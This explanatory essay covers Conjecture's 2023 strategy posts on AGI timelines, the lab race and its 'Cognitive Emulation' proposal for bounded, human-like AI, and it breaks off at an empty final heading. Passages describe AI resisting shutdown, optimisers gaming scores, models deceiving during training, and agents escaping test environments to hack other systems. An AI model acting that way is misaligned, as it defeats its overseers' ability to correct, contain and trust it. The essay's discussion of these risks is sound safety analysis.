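# Conjecture's strategy posts of February 2023: "AGI in sight" and Cognitive Emulation

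## Conjecture and the state of AI in February 2023

Conjecture was a London company that worked on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. In February 2023 its staff published two posts on strategy, a week apart. In *AGI in sight* (2023), Andrea Miotti and Gabriel Alfour argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, might be less than five years away. They also argued that nobody knew how to make it safe and that the leading laboratories were racing to build it anyway. In *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), Connor Leahy and Alfour proposed instead building AI that reasons much as people do and whose abilities stay within limits that its builders can state in advance. Conjecture announced its closure in March 2026.

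### Language models in early 2023

The posts responded to rapid progress in large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn to predict text. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers used in them, often billions, to improve the predictions. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI introduced in 2020, learned from a very large body of writing, mostly from the web.

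A model that only predicts text may continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI addressed this by adding a training stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers from the model, a separate network learns to predict the rankings, and further training pushes the model towards answers that the separate network scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn a successor of GPT-3 into ChatGPT, which it released to the public on 30 November 2022. In its announcement, OpenAI credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs", but acknowledged that the chatbot would sometimes follow harmful instructions or show bias.

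ChatGPT had been out for eighty days when *AGI in sight* appeared. Google had announced a rival chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft, which had just made plans to invest billions in OpenAI, presented a new version of its Bing search engine the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft unveils new AI-powered upgrade for Bing search engine with OpenAI's ChatGPT* (2023). The new Bing could hold a conversation and draw on live web pages. Microsoft (2023) described the OpenAI model inside it as more powerful than ChatGPT, opened the new Bing to a limited group with a waiting list, and planned to reach millions of people within weeks. Miotti and Alfour, who were still writing their post, added a parenthesis noting that Microsoft had deployed "what could be OpenAI's GPT4" with a direct connection to the internet.

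ChatGPT and the new Bing were both built in a way that Conjecture distrusted, as end-to-end systems. An end-to-end system is a single network trained to turn input into output, with no steps designed by people in between. Older speech recognisers processed a recording in separate stages, such as one for sounds and another for words, and an engineer could inspect the output of each. An end-to-end recogniser uses one network to turn sound into text. It often works better, but nobody can tell from the numbers inside it why it produced a particular output. Interpretability research tries to find out why, and its mechanistic branch tries to work out the actual computation, as an engineer might take apart an unfamiliar machine to explain how it works.

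The lack of such an account matters for alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Part of that problem is corrigibility, which means that an AI lets its users correct it, redirect it or switch it off. Training does not guarantee corrigibility. A system that pursues a fixed goal will usually fail at it if someone switches the system off, so a capable enough system might act to prevent that. Researchers worry most about superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to stop such a system once it resisted.

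### The company

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group they had started with Leo Gao on a chat server in July 2020. EleutherAI set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3, which OpenAI had not released for others to run and study. In February 2022 the group gave away a model with 20 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Alfour had been chief executive of Marigold, a firm of more than thirty people that developed core software for the cryptocurrency Tezos.

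Conjecture introduced itself on 8 April 2022 in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* (Conjecture, 2022). Its founders expected AGI soon. They accepted the scaling hypothesis, the view that larger networks with more data and computing power will keep gaining abilities, and thought the first AGI would probably come from current machine-learning methods. They therefore had reason to study existing language models, and hoped to do so without making the most advanced models more capable.

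Conjecture's investors included Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), written by two anonymous authors, one of them a technical safety researcher, estimates Conjecture's funding for 2022 at roughly $10 million, most of it commercial investment. It counts at least 22 employees by June 2023. It also argues that Leahy contributed to the race between laboratories by founding EleutherAI, because the group helped bring about Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

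Safety research more often depends on donations or a large laboratory's budget than on a company that sells products. Conjecture's founders argued that the commercial form would let them raise money quickly and stay free to expand their research, especially if they could choose among many investors. They kept complete control. Replying to a reader under *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* on LessWrong, the company said it had told investors it never wanted to give up that control, even if it someday sold shares to the public. The anonymous critics doubted that control would be enough. According to them, venture capital firms owned about a third of the company, and investors with little interest in alignment would want to see a path to profit before investing more. The usual paths to profit in AI involve making models more capable, or at least showing other investors that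 capable models sell.

### The research of 2022

The three main parts of Conjecture's first programme were interpretability, a new way of thinking about LLMs, and the history and philosophy of alignment research. Rules on secrecy applied to the whole programme.

The main interpretability result came from *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), whose co-authors included all three founders. Many neurons, the smallest computing units in a network, respond to several unrelated things, which makes networks hard to interpret. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both dogs' noses and metal poles. Black and colleagues instead used the geometry of a common type of neuron, which takes an input x and outputs max(0, w·x + b), where training has fixed the weights w and the number b. Such a neuron outputs zero on one side of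 the boundary w·x + b = 0 and is active on the other. Together, many neurons divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, or polytopes. Within each polytope the same neurons are active throughout, so the whole network reduces to a single formula of the form Ax + c, which is much easier to analyse. In experiments on image classifiers and language models, Black and colleagues found regions that held a single meaning where individual neurons, or combinations of them, mixed several. A drawback of the method is that the number of regions grows exponentially as neurons are added.

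The company's most popular post, "Simulators", came out of its work on LLMs. Two people published it in September 2022 under the shared pseudonym janus. Alignment theory had mostly imagined an AI with a goal of its own, but janus argued that a model such as GPT-3 is more like a set of laws of physics: the user's text sets up a scene, the model predicts how it would continue, and any goals belong to the characters in it. The same model can write a smuggler's plan or a customs officer's equally well. *Janus' simulators* (Alexander, 2023) brought the idea to a wider readership a few weeks before Conjecture's strategy posts and applied it to ChatGPT. On this view, ChatGPT's helpful assistant is another character, which RLHF has trained the model to keep playing. The model is still dangerous because if it can simulate any character, it can simulate a harmful one.

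Safety research can also produce discoveries that make AI more powerful, and Conjecture wrote rules to contain them. *Conjecture: Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022), made public that July, covers information that could bring AGI closer, such as a new technique for training networks faster. The policy also forbids staff to let outsiders know that Conjecture is interested in a published technique, because the interest alone might draw attention to it. Only a named list of people may know about a secret project, only certain groups may know about a private one, and anyone may know about a public one. The reason for keeping the lists short is that each added person makes a leak more likely. If each person has a 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that thirty people all do so is 0.95³⁰, about 21 per cent.

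As coordinator, Leahy had access to every project, and anyone who intentionally leaked information would be dismissed, including senior leaders. This was a large change for former members of EleutherAI, which gave its models away. The anonymous critics considered the policy normal by the standards of hedge funds or classified research, but they objected that it gave only the chief executive a full view of the company, which made it harder for employees to judge its strategy. Leahy and Alfour put their Cognitive Emulation post through a review under the policy before publishing it, and they withheld most technical details because, they said, other developers were racing towards powerful AI.

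### The retrospective and the change of direction

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, the three founders and their colleague Chris Scammell published *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*. They wrote that most of their efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They had found no new method for making networks more interpretable, and nothing they had done had slowed the growth of AI capabilities relative to safety.

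Conjecture was just as blunt about individual projects. It said the polytope work had "negligible" practical use so far, because it gave researchers nothing they could now do differently. "Simulators" had taken months and helped newcomers, but experienced researchers did not find it useful. Refine, a programme meant to produce independent researchers with radically different ideas, had mostly taught its five participants about the field. No other organisation had publicly adopted an infohazard policy like Conjecture's. Conjecture had lost some of its time trying to make research attractive to funders, and money was still short when the retrospective came out, twelve days after FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange, filed for bankruptcy.

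Commenting on the retrospective on the Alignment Forum, Ben Pace welcomed its candid distinction between shipping work the company liked and making progress on alignment. The anonymous critics agreed with Conjecture's leaders that the output was weak but disagreed about the cause. The leaders thought they had spent too long on polish and resolved to publish faster and rougher work, while the critics found many of the posts hard to understand and wanted more rigour before publication.

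Two decisions in the retrospective led directly to the posts of February 2023. The founders had at first dismissed the idea that AI developers might coordinate, but now reported that they were working on coordination directly. They also gave up their many projects for a single, still unnamed "unifying agenda". The critics date the work on Cognitive Emulation from that month. The company lost staff over the change. The départing staff included janus, who left in late 2022, and many of the interpretability researchers, including Lee Sharkey, who left after the turn to the new agenda.

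### Two posts on LessWrong

Both strategy posts appeared on Conjecture's site and on LessWrong, a discussion site founded in 2009 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. LessWrong began with essays on reasoning and decision-making and became one of the main places where people argue about AI risk. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for more technical work. Anyone can read it, but only approved members can post there directly. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply. Conjecture had named the Alignment Forum as its main outlet from the start.

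A post on these sites could reach much of the small field of alignment research within days, without going through a journal or reviewer. The commenters on drafts of the infohazard policy give an idea of the audience. They included Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano (who had helped to develop RLHF), and Evan Hubinger, another well-known alignment researcher. Readers also vote on posts. A later listing in LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* shows a score of 228 and 135 comments for *AGI in sight*, and 195 and 46 for *Cognitive Emulation*. The bleak assessment in the first post drew far more discussion than the plan in the second, perhaps because the plan had so few details to discuss.

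Conjecture's site dates *AGI in sight*, by Miotti and Alfour, to 18 February 2023, and *Cognitive Emulation*, by Leahy and Alfour, to 25 February. Miotti and Alfour ended their post doubtful that anyone would fully solve alignment soon. They recommended narrower problems on which researchers could measure progress sooner, and named one, "ensuring the boundedness of AI systems". A bounded system has a limit on its capabilities that its builders can state in advance and enforce. A week later, Leahy and Alfour presented Cognitive Emulation as a way to get such systems. They aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", which they considered a far simpler task and a useful step towards full alignment.

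## "AGI in sight": the case that labs were racing towards AGI without a way to make it safe

Miotti and Alfour wrote that humanity was in "the end-game for AGI" and losing. They gave three reasons: AGI might arrive within five years, nobody had a safety method that worked, and the companies most able to build AGI were competing to do it first. They argued each point briefly, mostly through examples, and acknowledged at the end that they had not explained their reasoning in depth.

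### AGI within five years

In "AGI in sight", Miotti and Alfour wrote that there was a "significant probability" of AGI arriving in less than five years, or before 18 February 2028, but they gave no figure. They cited recent systems as evidence. Agent57, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had beaten a standard human score on 57 Atari games. DeepMind's Gato was a single network that could play games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Whisper transcribed speech, and Stable Diffusion drew pictures from descriptions. They also cited some robots, and claimed that AI was already superhuman at nearly any task for which someone could define a benchmark, or standard test.

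In "AGI in sight", Conjecture wrote that it could think of no remaining obstacle to AGI that it expected to last more than six months once somebody put effort into removing it. This does not by itself give a date for AGI. Ten such obstacles could take up to five years if labs had to deal with them one after another, but at most six months if they could work on all of them at once.

A commenter on Conjecture's LessWrong post, who thought AGI was about eight or nine years away, compared the six-month figure with past projects. DeepMind's AlphaGo took at least a year and a half to play Go at a professional standard. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, took at least two and a half years, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took at least three. All three had large, well-funded teams working on problems much narrower than AGI. The commenter granted that computing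 power had grown since then and that no company had put its whole staff on any of these projects. Other readers disputed the claim about benchmarks, arguing that researchers tend to choose tasks on which AI has a chance of winning. Several complained that Miotti and Alfour had not defined AGI, saying that ChatGPT already qualified under a loose definition.

In the most contentious part of the post, Miotti and Alfour asked readers who saw major obstacles to AGI to say so, but added, "please do not state what those obstacles are". They gave no reason, though readers assumed the concern was that a public list might help AGI developers. One reader defended the request, arguing that naming an obstacle is pointless if you are wrong and dangerous if you are right. Another objected that it made the debate unhealthy, because the forecast depended on the absence of obstacles and nobody could openly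 test it. A third bet that ten authors from the main machine-learning conferences could together name more than ten obstacles. A reader who had worked in AI on and off since 1979 withheld an obstacle until someone else had written about it, then said that language models did not yet act as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) made a better argument for short timelines, based on the computing power used to train models. That had grown about 250-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Anthropic guessed that it had grown another 50-fold by 2023. The company expected roughly a further 1,000-fold increase over five years. If models kept improving with computing power as they had before, the next jump in capability would be much larger than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Anthropic thought this supported a more than 10 per cent chance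 that broadly human-level AI would arrive within a decade, a more cautious forecast than Conjecture's.

Conjecture's own staff were also more cautious than the post might suggest, and most expected AGI after the five-year window. *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) reports a poll of staff from April 2023. Of the 23 respondents, 18 gave a date for AGI. The most common central estimates were 2030 and 2035, and the earliest was 2027. Everyone who answered still saw at least a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030. Sala warned that the forecasting site Metaculus, whose definition of AGI the survey used, had probably influenced the answers with its own forecast of 2031.

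As of December 2026, the window has a little over fourteen months left, and the forecast looks much better now than it did to its critics. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the obstacle the reader from 1979 had in mind has largely gone. Another LessWrong reader wrote in 2023 that an AI breakthrough in science or mathematics would be a reason for more concern, but thought one unlikely for the time being. In December 2026 Anthropic posted a proof by one of its internal models that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

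However, people still direct much of the work. At Google DeepMind, about 88 per cent of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Whether this counts as AGI depends on the definition, which Miotti and Alfour did not give. Their six-month claim has held up less well, since companies were already trying to build agents when the post appeared and took about three years to build ones that could do day-long tasks.

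### No working safety method

Miotti and Alfour's second claim rested on five observations. Language models made things up, and nobody knew how to prevent it at scale. Optimisers, programs that search for whatever scores highest on some measure, often achieved high scores in ways their designers had not intended, such as by breaking the simulation they ran in. Researchers could explain almost none of large models' decisions. Models trained with RLHF were still often unhelpful, untruthful and inconsistent. Finally, nobody had predicted what GPT-3 would be able to do, and users were still finding new abilities more than two years after its release.

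Miotti and Alfour expected more powerful models to fail more seriously. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a network fail, such as a photograph with changes too small for a person to notice. Miotti and Alfour thought such failures were typical of what happens when a strong enough search targets a network's weaknesses, and they expected stronger optimisation to find more of them.

They also doubted that better monitoring or interpretability would be enough, because an advanced system could do much of its reasoning outside its own network, for instance in notes to itself or in other programs. Even a perfect account of the network would then leave out part of what the system was doing.

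Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, objected to the three sources Miotti and Alfour had linked to as evidence of its failures. In his reading, the first showed that RLHF makes a model's answers less varied, the second showed that it changes a model's apparent personality, and the third mostly repeated the first two before turning to theory. He thought models gave unhelpful and untruthful answers mainly because they had limited ability to predict what people would rate highly, and that this problem was shrinking as models improved.

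Yet Christiano also called RLHF "obviously inadequate for aligning really powerful models", because a deceptive model could behave well throughout training and people would eventually be unable to judge the consequences of what an AI proposed. He and Conjecture agreed about where RLHF would fail but disagreed about whether the chatbot faults of 2023 were early signs of that failure. Christiano had the better argument here, because mistakes made without deception are weak evidence of how a deceptive system would behave.

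Anthropic also conceded that "no one knows how to train very powerful AI systems" to be reliably helpful, honest and harmless. It was more optimistic about predicting AI performance, as its researchers had found that overall performance rises predictably with computing power, though they acknowledged that particular changes could still be sudden.

Sala surveyed Conjecture staff on how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 70 per cent and the mean was 59. With deliberate misuse included, the median was 80 and the mean was 71. Nobody gave less than 10 per cent. The questions set no time limit, which Sala thought could raise the answers, and people who took jobs at Conjecture were presumably already more worried than most. The figures therefore give little independent support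 to the company's argument.

Events in 2026 provided stronger support. In 2023 the well-known cases of optimisers breaking their setup came mostly from games and simulations, where they did no harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a December 2026 Reuters report on the European Commission's plans to investigate both companies. These incidents are strong evidence that two leading laboratories could not reliably contain the systems they were testing. An agent may break out simply because another computer holds something useful for its task, so the incidents are weak evidence that AI has a goal of escaping human control.

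### The race, and the arguments for it

Miotti and Alfour compared the race to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. They gave three examples. The startup Adept was training a network to use every software tool in the world and called this the "most practical and safest path to general intelligence". DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence" by building ever more general systems. OpenAI's mission put more weight on safety, but they blamed the company for doing much to start the race with GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

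The mission statements show that these companies wanted to build AGI, but not that they were hurrying to build it first. Google and Microsoft announced rival chatbots a day apart in February 2023, which was better evidence of a race. Miotti and Alfour mentioned only Microsoft's announcement.

They also wrote that there had been "literally no regulation whatsoever to slow down AGI development", and that they knew of no major laboratory that had publicly shown interest in slowing down. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, one reader cited OpenAI's charter as an exception, because it promised to assist other organisations with safety instead of racing them in the last stages before AGI. Another cited American limits on exports of advanced chips to China, but someone replied that these were meant to hold back one country and did not slow the leading laboratories.

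The statement about regulation is now out of date. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The United States has the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Neither measure limits how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop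 one, so Miotti and Alfour's underlying complaint still largely holds.

The post lists eight arguments for racing that its authors had heard repeatedly. One is that safety is a minor problem, so faster progress simply benefits people. Two are about who wins: better us than an authoritarian country, or than a less careful organisation. Four hold that speed can itself make AI safer:

- Stronger AI could help with safety research.
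- Building AGI early would leave more time to study it before others had it.
- An early AGI would have less computing power with which to improve itself or take over.
- A large accident along the way might convince the public and governments of the danger.

The last argument is that policymakers understand AI too poorly to slow it down, so engineers should stay in charge.

Miotti and Alfour did not rebut any of these. They remarked that "arguments are soldiers", a LessWrong phrase for using arguments to help one's side win, and that many more people had an interest in defending the race than in slowing it. A reader on the EA Forum accused them of using arguments this way themselves. Even if their remark was fair, people with an interest in a conclusion can still be right about it. Two laboratories soon made their own case at length.

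### The laboratories' case

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) six days after the Conjecture post. It argued that society would adapt better to a gradual arrival of AGI than to a sudden one, and that releasing weaker systems first would let the company learn from their failures and avoid having only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI also wrote that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, and that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm. But it accepted much of what Miotti and Alfour wanted, saying that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments and might at some point have to limit how fast they increased computing power.

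Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to the most advanced models. The worst problems might appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. One of these is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Researchers also need to see how each method changes as models grow. If large models are dangerous, proving it will probably require experiments on them. Anthropic admitted that such work could speed up development of the technology it feared. It had kept its first Claude model for research in 2022 and released a version only after publicly available models had narrowed the gap. Anthropic wrote that if safety turned out to be practically unsolvable, its job would be to gather the evidence and raise the alarm so that the world could stop development.

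OpenAI's argument works only if its releases make progress more gradual overall. ChatGPT may have had the opposite effect, since Google announced a competitor within ten weeks. OpenAI acknowledged that releases might accelerate an unsafe race and promised to change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits, but it did not say how anyone would know when that had happened. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) compared the statement to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists ask once climate change becomes a real threat.

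Anthropic's case would be weaker if safety researchers could learn nearly as much from models a generation behind the best, and experiments could help settle whether they can. In notes on *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety*, Andy Matuschak objected that Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would all have strong incentives to go faster, and that the company had not explained why it would resist those incentives or whether other laboratories would use its safety work.

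Any developer can claim to be more careful than its rivals, and if each acts on that belief, they all race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, models this situation. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and the risk rises. Above a certain number of firms, each keeps racing even though it would expect a net loss from achieving AGI. A careful firm that joins such a race adds a competitor, and the others keep racing if it drops out.

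The most direct answer to the fear of rivals is therefore a limit on all of them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while leaving current, safe AI in use. It would answer the argument about authoritarian countries only if those countries joined and others could check that they complied. A LessWrong reader who found that argument the most convincing of the eight doubted that China or Russia would ever agree.

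### Questioning people, and questions for Conjecture

Miotti and Alfour's advice in February 2023 was much more modest than a treaty. They urged readers to ask people in AI whether they thought the world should race towards AGI, what their employer was doing to speed it up or slow it down, and what plan they and their employer had for alignment. If people did not know of a plan, readers should ask whether they had raised it with their boss. They should then share the answers through private networks or on Twitter. Miotti and Alfour reasoned that secrecy helps people who tell each listener what they want to hear, and that open discussion exposes the inconsistencies.

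"AGI in sight" warned readers that it came from a possible competitor of the labs and should be treated as biased. It also hinted that things were worse than it could disclose, because people had spoken in confidence. One reader on the EA Forum objected that nobody could check such hints, and that safety work would be more useful than gossip. The post's questions were reasonable, and the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic answered several of them within three weeks, though nothing suggests that the post prompted either statement.

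Conjecture soon faced similar questions. In June 2023 the anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* set out evidence that Leahy's earlier work at EleutherAI had contributed to the race. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, had been active on EleutherAI's chat server and, as the critics understood it, recruited much of his first team there. Stability AI credited EleutherAI with supporting both Stable Diffusion and a later language model. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI computing power and then sold access to EleutherAI's models. The critics acknowledged that safety researchers had made good use of these models, and they considered Conjecture's contribution to the race far smaller than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

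Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They replied that the critics were blaming the wrong people for the race. They argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because they had always wanted to, not because of market pressure, and that anyone serious about stopping the race should push for a ban. They also said that no leader of the three companies had signed the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, calling for a pause in AI development. The critics answered that they were still concerned about Conjecture, whatever other laboratories did. The critics were right that the reply did not challenge the record on EleutherAI, but that record has no bearing on whether Miotti and Alfour were correct about the larger companies.

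### From a blog post to a campaign for a ban

The belief that the laboratories were racing by choice shaped the authors' later work. An agreement among the companies might be enough if competition alone drove them, but someone else would have to stop them if they wanted superintelligence for its own sake. *The Compendium* (2024), by Leahy, Alfour, Miotti and two co-authors, made this argument for a general audience. It described "ideologically motivated companies" that had won the support of large technology firms and were now drawing in governments. Leahy and his co-authors meant it to collect the arguments that *AGI in sight* had only sketched, together with proposals for avoiding catastrophe.

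Miotti went on to lead ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI's *The Race to AGI* repeats a version of the old claim about obstacles, arguing that progress no longer depends on scientific insight, only on resources such as chips, electricity and data. The target is now superintelligence, which ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines as AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. It warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and asks governments to prevent anyone from building it. By its own count, ControlAI has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024 and won the support of over 125 in Britain and 30 in Canada.

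Bills to ban superintelligence exist in both the United States and Britain, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Food & Water Watch's petition to Congress supporting the bill also calls for a pause on advanced AI until there are sufficient safety mechanisms. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot". The British government had already declined to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel. More than 70 members of both houses of Parliament had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it in September 2026, and the government replied that it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want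 a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

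## Cognitive Emulation: the proposal to build bounded systems that reason as people do

A ban on superintelligence would leave open what developers should build instead. In February 2023, Conjecture had proposed building systems that were bounded but not necessarily aligned. A Cognitive Emulation system, or CoEm, would solve problems in steps that people could follow, and its builders would know in advance how much it could do.

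In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), Leahy explained to the host, Spencer Greenberg, how bounded systems differ from aligned ones. An aligned system does what its user really wants, even when the user makes a mistake. In Leahy's example, a user asks to be shot in the foot. An aligned system would refuse and bring flowers, while a CoEm, which is only bounded, would take off the whole leg. Leahy did not know how to build an aligned system, or even where to start. A bounded one seemed easier to him because its builders would need to know only what it could do and would not have to give it good judgement about what people want.

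### Playing chess for human reasons

Conjecture wanted its systems to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Strong human players recognise familiar patterns, pick out a few promising moves and think each one through. They can usually explain their choice to a pupil. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, instead searched millions of positions a second. DeepMind's AlphaZero trained a neural network by playing against itself.

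Both machines play superbly, but they don't choose moves the way people do. A chess-playing CoEm would reason like a strong human player. It would probably lose to AlphaZero, but someone who knew chess could follow its thinking and guess what kinds of mistakes it would make. Conjecture wanted systems that people could understand in the same way for science, engineering and office work.

### Copying thought and keeping track of Magic

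The first of the proposal's five parts concerns what to copy. An emulator is a program that lets one machine behave like another, so that a modern laptop can run games written for an old console. It reproduces what the console did without reproducing its circuits. Conjecture likewise wanted to reproduce the logic of human thought without simulating neurons. Builders could use neural networks, ordinary code or anything else, as long as the results matched what a human mind would logically do and the emulation did not "leak", Conjecture's term for strange background behaviour that nobody had accounted for.

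Conjecture compared this with Rust, a programming language that by default rejects code that could misuse the computer's memory. Programmers who need to bypass these checks must mark the relevant code with the keyword "unsafe". That code may be correct, but if a memory error occurs, engineers know to look there first.

Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, which includes most modern machine learning and much of human intuition. AI developers usually give their systems new abilities by adding more Magic, in the form of larger networks and more computing power. The second part of the proposal was for builders of a CoEm to use as little Magic as possible and to record where they used it and why, though Conjecture accepted that many useful functions would need some.

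This separates CoEms from "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's word for simulations of physical human brains. Yudkowsky and others considered ems a comparatively safe route to AGI because a faithful copy of a person should act like that person. They would be trusting the copying process, and the copy itself would still be a black box. Conjecture wanted people to be able to trust a CoEm by examining the finished system, however it was made.

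### Staying within human limits

The third part was to predict, track and limit what a system can do. Conjecture objected that although language models improve steadily overall with more computing power, developers cannot tell from this which abilities will appear along the way. A developer who cannot predict the next model's abilities cannot tell when a harmless series of models will turn dangerous. If the builders understood each component of a CoEm and how they all fitted together, they could work out the limit first and then keep the system below it.

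Greenberg asked what it would mean for a system to be no smarter than a person, since Deep Blue was already superhuman at chess and ChatGPT had read more than anyone alive. Leahy conceded that the phrase was poor and preferred to say that a CoEm solves problems the way people do. It would still outperform people in some ways, because it would not need sleep or have emotional problems. But it should not be able to invent a technology that the mathematician John von Neumann could not have invented. Leahy wanted to give each user something like a thousand human-level helpers rather than one helper a thousand times smarter than a person.

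The proposal depends on how a CoEm behaves as well as on limiting its intelligence. Earlier in the same interview, Leahy said that a thousand copies of an amoral von Neumann, all told to make money, could probably destroy the world.

The fourth part of Conjecture's proposal addressed this by keeping systems in the human regime, the range of capability and behaviour found in people. Laws and institutions rely on limits people share. A fine works on someone who wants to keep their money, and a rule that two people must approve a payment works because neither can easily deceive or bypass the other. These limits are emotional and cultural as well as intellectual, and people also want to protect themselves. Conjecture argued that ordinary laws would fail for AGI because nobody could ensure that an AGI had the limits those laws depend on. A CoEm would have them, and its failures would tend to be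 of kinds people recognise.

Conjecture's test for this was whether someone could replace the people in any scheme with CoEms without breaking the scheme or greatly changing how it behaves. Suppose a bank replaces one of its two payment clerks with an AI. The AI passes if it approves and rejects roughly the payments a good clerk would. It fails if it finds a way to send money without the second approval, using a trick no clerk would have thought of, even if it does the rest of the job well. Conjecture said a system that failed the test might be just a "slightly fancier unaligned AGI".

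Conjecture argued for emulating human reasoning on the grounds that people have long experience of one another, know roughly when human thinking works well enough, and have learned to keep the damage within acceptable limits when it does not. The proposal does not assume that people are inherently good or safe, and Conjecture did not expect human thinking to work well in extreme conditions, such as 100,000 years of repeated self-improvement.

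### Flexible, and more or less willing to be corrected

The last part concerns how users would direct a CoEm. Conjecture observed that people are "sorta, kinda, sometimes, corrigible-ish". They accept correction some of the time and can turn their effort to very different goals. For example, employees do many kinds of work for pay, scientists design experiments to answer new questions, and speedrunners put enormous effort into lowering a fairly arbitrary number, the time they take to finish a video game. Conjecture expected that copying human thought would fairly naturally produce this retargetability, the ability to take on a new task without changing in other ways.

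It also expected that builders could leave out most emotions, values and desires. Leahy told Greenberg that a CoEm is neither an agent nor a person in a box. A human user would supply the aims, and the CoEm would do the reasoning. This design answers the worry about a thousand von Neumanns, who were dangerous because they pursued a goal without restraint. But leaving out emotions and desires fits awkwardly with the fourth part, since a system without fear or ambition lacks some of the limits that laws rely on.

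### Why Conjecture thought human-like reasoning was enough

Leahy's main argument that such a system is possible drew on how people build complicated things. No single person fully understands a modern computer. Many thousands of people at Apple, its chip manufacturer TSMC and other companies have to cooperate to make one, which they can do only by explaining their work to one another. Someone with enough time could, in principle, question the engineers, read the source code and study the physics of transistors without reaching a step that no human can understand. Leahy argued that if ordinary human reasoning can produce a computer, AI can be very useful without reasoning in ways alien to people.

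Leahy also thought that the methods people use to work together must be fairly simple, because a person can hold only about seven things in mind at once and must express complicated thoughts in imprecise words. Much of human thinking therefore takes place outside the brain, in notes, tools and institutions, where a machine could copy it one step at a time.

Greenberg objected that scientists often follow hunches they cannot explain, and lay out their reasoning only later, when they defend the result. Leahy largely agreed. He guessed that reproducing human intuition cleanly would take about 50 years of research, but thought that LLMs already captured most of the intuition a CoEm would need. A CoEm would therefore use neural networks for small intuitive steps and connect those steps with reasoning that people could inspect.

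The user would receive a record of this reasoning along with the answer. Someone who asked for a computer program, for instance, could select any decision in the record and see the evidence and logic behind it. Leahy contrasted this with asking GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to explain itself. GPT-4 gives a plausible explanation, but if the user deletes it and asks again, the model may give a completely different one. The record would be more useful than such an explanation only if it showed the steps that actually produced the answer.

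### From limited helpers to safer AI

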